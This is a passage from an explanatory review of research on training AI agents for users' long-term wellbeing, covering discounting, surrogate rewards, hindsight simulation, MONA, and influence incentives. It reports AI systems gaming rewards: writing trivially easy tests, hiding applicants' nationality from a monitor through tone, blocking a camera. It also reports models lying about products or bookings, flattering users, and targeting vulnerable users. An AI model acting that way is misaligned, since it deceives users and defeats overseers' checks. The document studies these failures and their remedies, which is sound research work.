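This is the fraction of a reward's weight that remains after the first step of hyperbolic discounting. Each later step removes a smaller fraction, so a model with this constant factor is always at least as impatient as the real person. It may predict that somebody will give in to the distraction when they would not, but it never predicts that they will resist when they would give in. Moore and colleagues prove that the agent never misses a necessary reminder, under simplifying assumptions that include fully predictable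 outcomes and reminders that the agent treats as completely effective. Their factor also leads to fewer unnecessary reminders than a standard alternative, e^(−k), which makes the person look even more impatient. At k = 1, their factor is 0.50 and the alternative is 0.37.

They then relaxed some of these assumptions and ran simulations in 1,000 random worlds with 8 to 20 states each. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically. If the agent knew how actions led from one state to another, the hyperbolic model did as well as an agent with perfect information. If the agent had to learn this as it went, γ_safe did better, even though the hyperbolic model predicted more accurately how people valued their options. The hyperbolic model's few errors more often led the agent to miss a necessary reminder. The hyperbolic model also took several orders of magnitude more computation. Sending a reminder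 at every step did poorly because about 80% of the reminders were unnecessary.

An accurate model of human impatience is therefore most useful when the agent already understands the person's situation well. For an app with a new user, the simpler model is probably the better start, but the designer still needs to estimate k, possibly from a questionnaire. An agent that learned the discount factor from behaviour closed much of the gap when the goal was far away, so Moore and colleagues suggest starting from γ_safe and adjusting it as data come in.

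All the people in these experiments were simulated, and none of them revised their plans as time passed. The results therefore do not cover preference reversals like the one with 60 and 100 points, or remedies where people commit in advance. The experiments also assumed that reaching the goal was always the better outcome, whereas a real app would have to find out whether the user still wanted to do the exercises.

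A designer should not copy γ_safe from the model of the person into the agent's own reward. At k = 1, a reward ten steps away keeps 9% of its full weight under the hyperbolic curve but only 0.1% under γ_safe. Overstating a person's impatience makes the agent more careful when it predicts whether they need help, but using the same discount in the reward would make the agent ignore almost everything that happens to them later.

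## Getting a training signal for effects that come later

Even an agent that gives full weight to what happens to people later needs a reward for those effects before they occur. A tutoring model can go through thousands of practice conversations in a day, while a pupil's summer test is months away, so the designer has to reward it using a substitute for the test score.

For language models, the training signal is usually somebody's opinion of the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model trains on those predictions.

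### What ratings of single conversations miss

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), alignment myopia means focusing on what users prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to what follows. The paper compares benefits that people notice at once with costs that may build up over months of use:

| Part of wellbeing | Benefit at the time | Possible later cost |
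|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work | Weaker recall, critical thinking and expertise |
| Relationships | Company, advice, practice at talking | Weaker social skills, less patience with other people |
| Feelings | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, less emotional resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, freedom to explore without judgement | Less trust in one's own judgement, less sense of owning one's work |

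The table condenses a literature review, and the evidence for its entries varies. One entry draws on a year-long study of cancer specialists, who became more productive with AI early on but gradually lost expertise. Some lasting effects are good. For example, AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. The argument about ratings does not depend on how common the harms are, because someone who rates a conversation as it ends can only guess what it will lead to.

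*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. The assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is reasonable and would get a good rating, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single rating penalises that delay.

### A trial of AI advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured what happened after the conversation. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to nine groups, and each person talked to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight groups, people discussed a question about their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, was told to give actionable advice, and could see the person's details.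 The control group talked about hobbies.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score and measured it before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants came back for the last round. Of those who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high.

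Immediately after the conversation, the change in wellbeing was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. By then, people whose chatbot could see their details were slightly better off than other advice-takers, but no better off than people who had talked about hobbies.

Using the score at the end of the conversation as a reward would therefore have penalised personal advice for a dip that soon disappeared. An early measurement can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Whether people follow the advice is also an unreliable reward signal. Those who followed it improved more than those who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, possibly because people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

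The trial is good evidence that a model can influence what people do without making them better off than a chat about hobbies would. It found no lasting harm, but it tested one short conversation, used a filter that blocked harmful replies, and had no group without a chatbot. It also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

Follow-ups like this are more practical for checking a finished model than for training one. Denton and colleagues note that diary and panel studies are hard to scale up, and that changes in someone's life are hard to trace to a particular model behavior. The results also usually arrive after developers have finished building the model. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers how things turned out days or weeks later, and using the answers for training only once researchers have validated them. They accept that such data can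 be biased, sparse and intrusive, but argue that developers otherwise train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists have the same problem when they evaluate a job training programme that should raise people's earnings for decades. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one. The method has three steps:

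- In older records that contain both early and late outcomes, estimate how the late outcome depends on the early ones.
- In the new experiment, measure the early outcomes of people who did and did not take part in the programme.
- Use the estimate from the older records to predict each person's late outcome, and compare the two groups' averages.

Athey and colleagues could have estimated the nine-year effect of a California job training experiment on employment from the first six quarters of data alone. The standard errors would have been 35% smaller, because the prediction leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later careers.

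The method is valid only if the early outcomes capture everything the programme does to the late one, so that once you know somebody's early outcomes, knowing whether they took part doesn't improve your prediction of the late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* calls this the Prentice surrogacy assumption and gives the example of tumour size, which cancer researchers use as a stand-in for mortality. A drug that shrank tumours but damaged the heart would violate the assumption. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the older records as in the new group.

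A tutor can easily break the assumption. Suppose that, in past classes, a pupil's summer score averaged 20 + 0.6 × their practice score this week. The designer uses this formula to compare two tutors:

| Tutor | Practice score with the tutor's help | Predicted summer score | Actual summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hints | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| Gives answers | 90 | 74 | 44 |

The formula favours the wrong tutor because the second one raises practice scores without teaching anything. Liu and colleagues' first fractions trial showed a milder version of this reversal, where people with a chatbot solved more problems until they lost access to it. In the invented example, testing pupils without the tutor corrects this error. If the second tutor's pupils score 40 on their own, the formula correctly predicts 44.

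The assumption is more likely to fail in training than in an experiment. In an experiment, researchers use the index to evaluate a programme that somebody has already designed. An agent trained on the index tries many ways of acting and keeps the ones that raise the early outcomes, whether or not the late outcome improves. An index that works for every existing teaching method can therefore fail for the method the agent finds. Athey and colleagues derive the size of the bias when their assumptions fail, and offer ways to check those assumptions against further outcomes. A designer would have to repeat those checks on the trained agent.

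Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media platforms, show how this can go wrong. According to Denton and colleagues, early systems maximised clicks, views or likes. When platforms realised that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, many switched to measures such as whether people were still using the service much later. These measures cover a longer period, but they track an outcome for the platform rather than for the user. Continued use is a good proxy for benefit when people stay because the service helps them, but not when they stay because they can't stop. It also penalises a service that people leave because it has solved their problem.

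Anderson and colleagues propose early signals that are closer to the user's own good. The option that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. These scores are surrogates too, so researchers would have to check them against outcomes that matter. Using a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out takes more resources. The most resource-intensive option is to collect the outcomes themselves and prefer whole conversations that people regret less.

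### Showing the consequences before asking for a rating

Someone who rates a shopping assistant before the parcel arrives is basing the rating on a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this forecast the foresight value, meaning the utility the user expects given what they believe after the conversation. The assistant can raise it by making a product sound better than it is.

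Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating until the user has seen a simulated outcome. The user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A separate language model, the world model, then simulates what the user gets, and the user or another evaluator rates the assistant's service after seeing the result. The conversation affects what the user buys, but not how the world model simulates the purchase. False praise for a product therefore no longer earns the assistant a better rating if the simulation exposes it.

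Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace. In each round, the assistant could see a table of three products, such as televisions, with a price and eight features for each. The user could not see the features and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The researchers scored the user's true utility as follows:

- 0 if the user bought nothing.
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement.
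- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid.

Someone who paid $1,600 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 would get 1,000/1,600, or about 0.63.

A larger language model played both the user and the evaluator. The table shows average results for a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction scored from −1 to 1. PPO trains the assistant on new answers it generates during training, while DPO trains it on a fixed set of comparisons.

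| Training method | When the evaluator gave the rating | Satisfaction | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something unsuitable, yet satisfaction was near the maximum. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. An assistant that talked everybody out of buying would have scored 0, so 0.18 is a positive but modest result. The simulation did not have to be very accurate, since utility under PPO was still 0.12 when the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes.

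The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of a newer assistant, Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, made a decision and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on simulated hindsight |
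|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Both assistants received almost the same first ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters.

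The study is weaker evidence about distant effects, because its "later" outcome was a single fact already in the product table, and participants learned it within the same session. Simulating a pupil's summer test would require a good model of how that pupil learns. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages.

Their own mathematics shows how far a simulation may have to run. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the difference in return between two ways of acting can be wrong by at most

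γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 72 points after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 1,000. A simulation that stopped at the effective horizon of 100 steps could therefore still miss a great deal. If each step is a day, the simulation would have to cover nearly three years to miss almost nothing.

### Approving one step at a time

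Hindsight simulation rewards any plan that leads to a result that looks good, even if nobody understands the plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Reward hacking is hardest to detect when it takes several steps, because each step can look harmless and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

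MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer looks at each action and estimates how much it improves future prospects. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent ignores rewards from later steps, as if γ were 0. An ordinary reward with γ = 0 would make the first worker in the workshop leave with the key. Under MONA, an overseer who knows that the second worker will need the key can approve of putting it back, and the agent receives that approval on the same step. The concern for the future comes from the overseer's judgement, and the agent gains nothing by setting up a reward for later.

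Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for the share of them its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. For example, it gave every test the same expected output. Its reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for passing did not affect how it learned to write tests.

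In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with more doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

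The third setting was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could score higher by obstructing the camera and pushing in a second block, provided this took no more than 99 extra steps. An agent with a long enough optimisation horizon did this, but the MONA agent did not.

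### What MONA gives up

In the coding and loan experiments, agents trained with MONA lost only reward that the designer would not have wanted them to earn. But MONA can also keep an agent from learning a good plan that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

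In the grid, adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent complete the task less reliably. Letting the agent count its own rewards for a few more steps before the approval took over restored good performance without bringing back the camera trick. But a longer horizon also gives the agent more room for reward hacking, so the designer has to balance performance against that risk. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, since MONA does not prevent the agent from misleading the overseer within a single step.

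The approval must not depend on what the agent's action leads to. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. This setup is close to hindsight simulation, which is why Farquhar and colleagues criticise Liang and colleagues' method. They would keep the ratings forward-looking and use other methods to catch single-step problems such as flattery.

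Which method fits depends on what the overseer can check. A shopper who can't check the assistant's claims is better off seeing the outcome before rating it. An overseer who can check each step but might miss a plan spread over many steps has more reason to use MONA.

For later wellbeing, MONA relies entirely on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer wrongly believes that giving answers helps pupils learn, the agent will give answers all year, and the pupils' summer test results will not correct this. The overseer could still learn from records of pupils taught by other people, because the agent had no influence on those results. Farquhar and colleagues also allow for more elaborate forecasts, such as research projects or prediction markets, but warn that these can bring the problem back. For example, traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary might correctly predict a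 high reward without explaining why.

### When ratings already include the future

Ordinary ratings often include a forecast by accident, unlike an overseer's approval under MONA, which is meant to include one. An agent that adds these ratings up over time can then count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a lesson will benefit a pupil by 10 points, and a rater gives every step 10 points because they can see where it is heading. The agent earns 20 points for a two-step lesson and 50 for a five-step one, so it has a reason to drag the lesson out even though the pupil gains 10 either way.

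*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she prefers the taste will cook more vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices assume that people compare two short stretches of behaviour only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues instead suppose that people also count the value of the state in which each stretch ends. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The agent then treats reaching a state with good prospects as if the good results had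 already happened.

Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The stepping stone has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move on needs about 102 steps per round and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. If the rater gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads to the goal, staying there earns 5 points per step, while a full round earns 105 points in about 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises its average rating therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any rating for the stepping stone above 0.99, less than 1% of the goal's rating, is enough to cause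 this.

A one-step agent's choices can be worked out from the same numbers, although Marklund and colleagues do not do this. The agent chooses the action whose next state has the higher expected rating. The common state has a rating of 0 throughout, and in the last row of the table the ratings equal the value function measured relative to that state.

| Stepping stone | Goal | True reward per step if the agent maximises its average rating | True reward per step if it optimises one step |
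|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true reward) | 100 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 97.1 | 99.0 | −1 | 0.97 |

With the true rewards, the one-step agent never leaves the common state, because it looks only one step ahead and the next state has a negative reward. It needs the other ratings, which account for later effects, even though those ratings make the agent that adds them up fail. With them, it leaves the stepping stone because moving on is rated 99.0 and staying is rated 97.1. It would get stuck there only if the rater scored the stepping stone at least as high as the goal.

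The example is so sensitive because the agent can't reach the goal often but can repeat the stepping stone as often as it likes. Both conditions can occur in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained with a learned reward to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is a useful early exercise, and a reward learned from good therapists' sessions would probably be high for it. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist could collect more reward by repeating the exercise forever. Similarly, a tutor could keep a pupil on the verge of understanding fractions, because the pupil can master them only once.

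A designer who wants the agent to plan further ahead can reward progress instead of position. Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward, where Φ is an estimate of how promising a state is. At γ = 1, staying on the stepping stone adds 97.1 − 97.1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by waiting there. This speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, but the designer still has to supply the true reward for the final outcome.

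Raters can also score each action by how much worse it is than the best available one. The best action then gets 0, and staying on the stepping stone gets about −1.97. In theory, an agent can safely add up these scores, but Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned scores were only approximately right. If a rater mistakenly gives staying +0.1, an agent that adds up its scores gains by staying forever, because moving on earns 0 at best. The one-step agent would also stay. If the rater also gave moving on +0.2, the one-step agent would move on, but the agent that adds up its scores could still earn more by staying and collecting +0.1 repeatedly.

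## Agents that change people to raise the score

Marklund and colleagues' stuck agent exploits a mistake that the rater has already made. An agent can also cause the mistake. If the reward depends on what people want, believe or report, the agent can raise it by changing the people and leaving their circumstances as they are. Any return it can gain this way is an influence incentive. A tutor whose reward is the pupil's satisfaction has several options:

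- It can make the pupil easier to satisfy, by arguing that nobody needs fractions.
- It can alter the pupil's beliefs, by calling wrong answers right.
- It can improve the report alone, by asking for a rating straight after a joke.

None of this can happen in Alamdari and colleagues' workshop example, where the second worker has fixed habits and the designer specifies the value function in advance.

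### When changing a preference pays

Suppose that the pupil rates every day with the tutor, and that the tutor's return is the sum of the ratings. The pupil wants to learn fractions and rates a day of good teaching 6. The tutor could instead spend five days arguing that fractions are useless. The pupil would rate those days 2, but would then be content to copy answers and would rate each later day 8. Over N days, teaching earns 6N, and persuading earns

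5 × 2 + 8(N − 5) = 8N − 30

The last column of the table scores the persuading tutor by the pupil's original standard, under which a day of copying is worth 1.

| Days | Teaching | Persuading | Persuading, by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 15 |
| 15 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| 30 | 180 | 210 | 35 |
| 100 | 600 | 770 | 105 |

Persuasion falls 20 points behind in the first five days and gains 2 points a day after that, so it scores higher over any period longer than 15 days. If the lessons never end and the tutor discounts future points by a factor of γ per day, persuasion scores higher when 2 + 6γ⁵ > 6, so γ must be above about 0.922.

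A designer could remove this incentive by setting γ to 0.9, but a summer test 270 days away would then have less than a trillionth of its full weight, so adding the test result to the reward would hardly affect what the tutor does. An agent that looks far enough ahead to count people's later wellbeing also has time to gain from influencing them.

### Whose standard counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases. It adds the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person judges the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change which state the person is in.

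Adding the missing information to the state was enough when time preferences differed or when the agent needed records of who had benefited. When the agent can change people, the added information lets it predict how they will change, but the designer still has to choose whose reward function to use to score the result.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original self scores being shown them at −100. Once he believes them, he scores each further step at +100. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy and he would come to hate it. Carroll and colleagues use examples like these to compare eight objectives:

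| Objective | What scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that step | Favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving those standards, and can still allow harmful influence |
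| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at that step, but the agent must not change how standards develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The standard at that step, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to know which standard is correct |
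| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Under initial reward, an agent gains nothing by changing the standard used to score it, but it may still change the person. Alamdari and colleagues' fixed value functions work in much the same way. Derek's assistant would talk him into poetry and keep him at it, even though the new Derek scores every step at −10. If the designer had learned Bob's standard after he became a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would win him back if he changed his mind. Retraining on Bob's latest preferences would not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

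Final reward counts the new Bob's +100 even for the step that changed him, so an agent can raise its score by influencing him within a single step. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone has already affected them. Hindsight simulation also uses the person's later judgement, so it is safe only if the conversation does not change what the person values.

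We can't tell from the numbers alone which self is right. Bob's −100 and +100 would also fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and later loves to play, and most people would side with the later self in that case. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics describes a different story.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is meant to avoid favoring any one of the standards the person could reach. The agent's policy must score at least as high as doing nothing by every one of those standards. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent must choose one that can't be replaced by another that scores higher by some standard and no lower by any. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

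*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that doing nothing always satisfies this criterion. This is slightly overstated, because doing nothing fails the second requirement whenever a better policy passes the first. The practical worry is still sound, because fewer policies pass when a person's possible selves disagree more, and even a self that only manipulation could create can veto a policy.

Better measurement would not solve the problem, because it arises even when the designer knows every standard and how the agent's actions change it, as Carroll and colleagues assumed. They suggest aiming for acceptable compromises, since people help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

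### What the horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a short horizon prevents influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of shortening it:

- Some influence becomes impossible to learn. An agent that optimises over five steps cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten. It cannot learn ten-step teaching either.
- Some influence stops being worthwhile. If doing nothing scores 0, influencing Bob earns −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so it pays only from the third step.
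- Some later costs disappear from view. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. An agent that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead does not.

For real-time reward, they prove a general version of the second effect for cases with two standards, predictable outcomes and no way back to the original standard. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best without it by a fixed margin, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the gain keeps adding up until it outweighs the finite loss from making the change.

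A short horizon therefore removes influence that takes many steps or raises the score only later. It does not remove flattery, false reassurance or clickbait, which raise the score immediately, so MONA does not rule them out either.

A longer horizon discourages quick tricks only if the harm they do eventually lowers the score. Users who have lost trust in a feed because of clickbait click less, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a pupil whom the tutor has persuaded to stop wanting to learn fractions does not complain about being unable to do them, so a longer horizon would not stop the tutor from persuading pupils this way.

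### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training would produce the quick kind of influence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The experiment covered 28 kinds of scenario with 128,000 opening prompts, and conversations lasted one or two turns.

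| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, and even advise on carrying it out |
| Booking | Good news about a booking, when they could not see that it had failed | To lie that it had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after taking a risky action | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the action |
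| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful support. Background details hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns a higher reward because a model that treated everybody alike would lose points with one group or the other. The result also held when the details did not mention gullibility.

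When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A designer should therefore not take such language as evidence that the agent is pursuing wellbeing.

The experiment is strong evidence that an agent can learn through training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but not that 2% of real users would react this way. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because the risky action always turned out well for the user. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-horizon manipulation.

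### Flattery in deployed chatbots

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. They predicted which replies would receive a heart (about 0.1% of messages did) and added that prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in a live test, each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
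|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart to close a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models learned to say goodbye, sometimes at every turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This clearly improved the feedback without serving the person. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

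Training a model to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

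The update did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway. The incident shows that an influence problem can look like an improvement in the numbers a company usually checks. It doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery, because several changes went in at once.

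*Who's in Charge?* found a similar pattern in Claude, another company's product. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of distorted belief, the most common severe type, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably discourage such distortion.

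They also found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached, and these people often regretted it immediately. In about 50 cases, people had adopted false beliefs that the AI confirmed, and most still held them. Asking people later can therefore reveal that an action did not suit them, but it often fails when the agent has changed the beliefs they use to judge the outcome.

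Flattery continued in 2026, mostly in particular subjects. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by Willison. In October, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when warranted.

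### Misleading people to make them more powerful

A reward for people's agency gives the agent less reason to change what they want, because the reward doesn't depend on which goals they have. It can still give the agent a reason to create false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent might give people wrong expectations of one another if they could achieve less with correct ones.

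For example, suppose two farmers share a pump. If one of them maintains it, each has enough water to achieve any of four goals. If both do, each can achieve any of eight. But each farmer stays at home if they expect the other to do the work, so normally only one turns up. An agent could tell each of them, falsely, that the other is not coming. Both would then turn up, and each farmer's power would rise from 2 bits to 3. With ξ = 1, the combined measure P would rise from 1 to 2, and the formula includes no penalty for the lie.

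Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the agent for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the agent's model predicts. Here each farmer expects the other to stay at home while the agent predicts that both will come, so the penalty would be large. The penalty would give the agent a reason to tell people what it expects others to do.

The penalty would miss lies that come true because people believe them. If each farmer turned up only when expecting the other to, the agent could falsely tell each that the other had promised to come. Both would then come, making their expectations correct. The agent would also need to know what people believe, and if its model of their behaviour were wrong, the penalty would reward it for spreading the error. Heitzig and Potham have not tested the idea. They also leave open whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens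 only when it increases measured power. This defence is weak, because farmers who discover the lie may stop trusting the agent and each other.

### Tests and remedies

A designer cannot find these failures by looking at ratings, because successful influence raises them. Standard safety benchmarks may miss the failures too. Williams and colleagues ran two flattery benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on their manipulative models and often found no change. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's.

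Testers can see targeting more clearly by sending the same request from users who differ only in their background and comparing the replies. When Williams and colleagues did this with their 2% model, it encouraged the vulnerable version of the user. However, testers have to guess which background details matter, and the model may have learned to respond to details they didn't test.

Influence that builds up slowly requires checks on whole conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a checker could approve many replies one by one and still miss repeated endorsement, or the later use of what a person confided. Anderson and colleagues cite reports of users who took ordinary supportive replies as confirmation of beliefs increasingly detached from reality.

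People's preferences also change without the agent, so to detect whether it changed them, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use it. Carroll and colleagues did not test any of their objectives with real people, so none is yet a proven remedy.

There is more evidence on remedies for flattery and false beliefs:

- Adding safety examples to the training data did little in Williams and colleagues' experiments, even when they made up 75% of it. It also improved benchmark scores, which could make a harmful model look safe.
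- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to notice.
- Giving user reactions less weight reduced the damage in Han and colleagues' live test. At a weight of 0.1, the model did not repeat its goodbyes, though it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when a reply is also helpful, but have not tried it.
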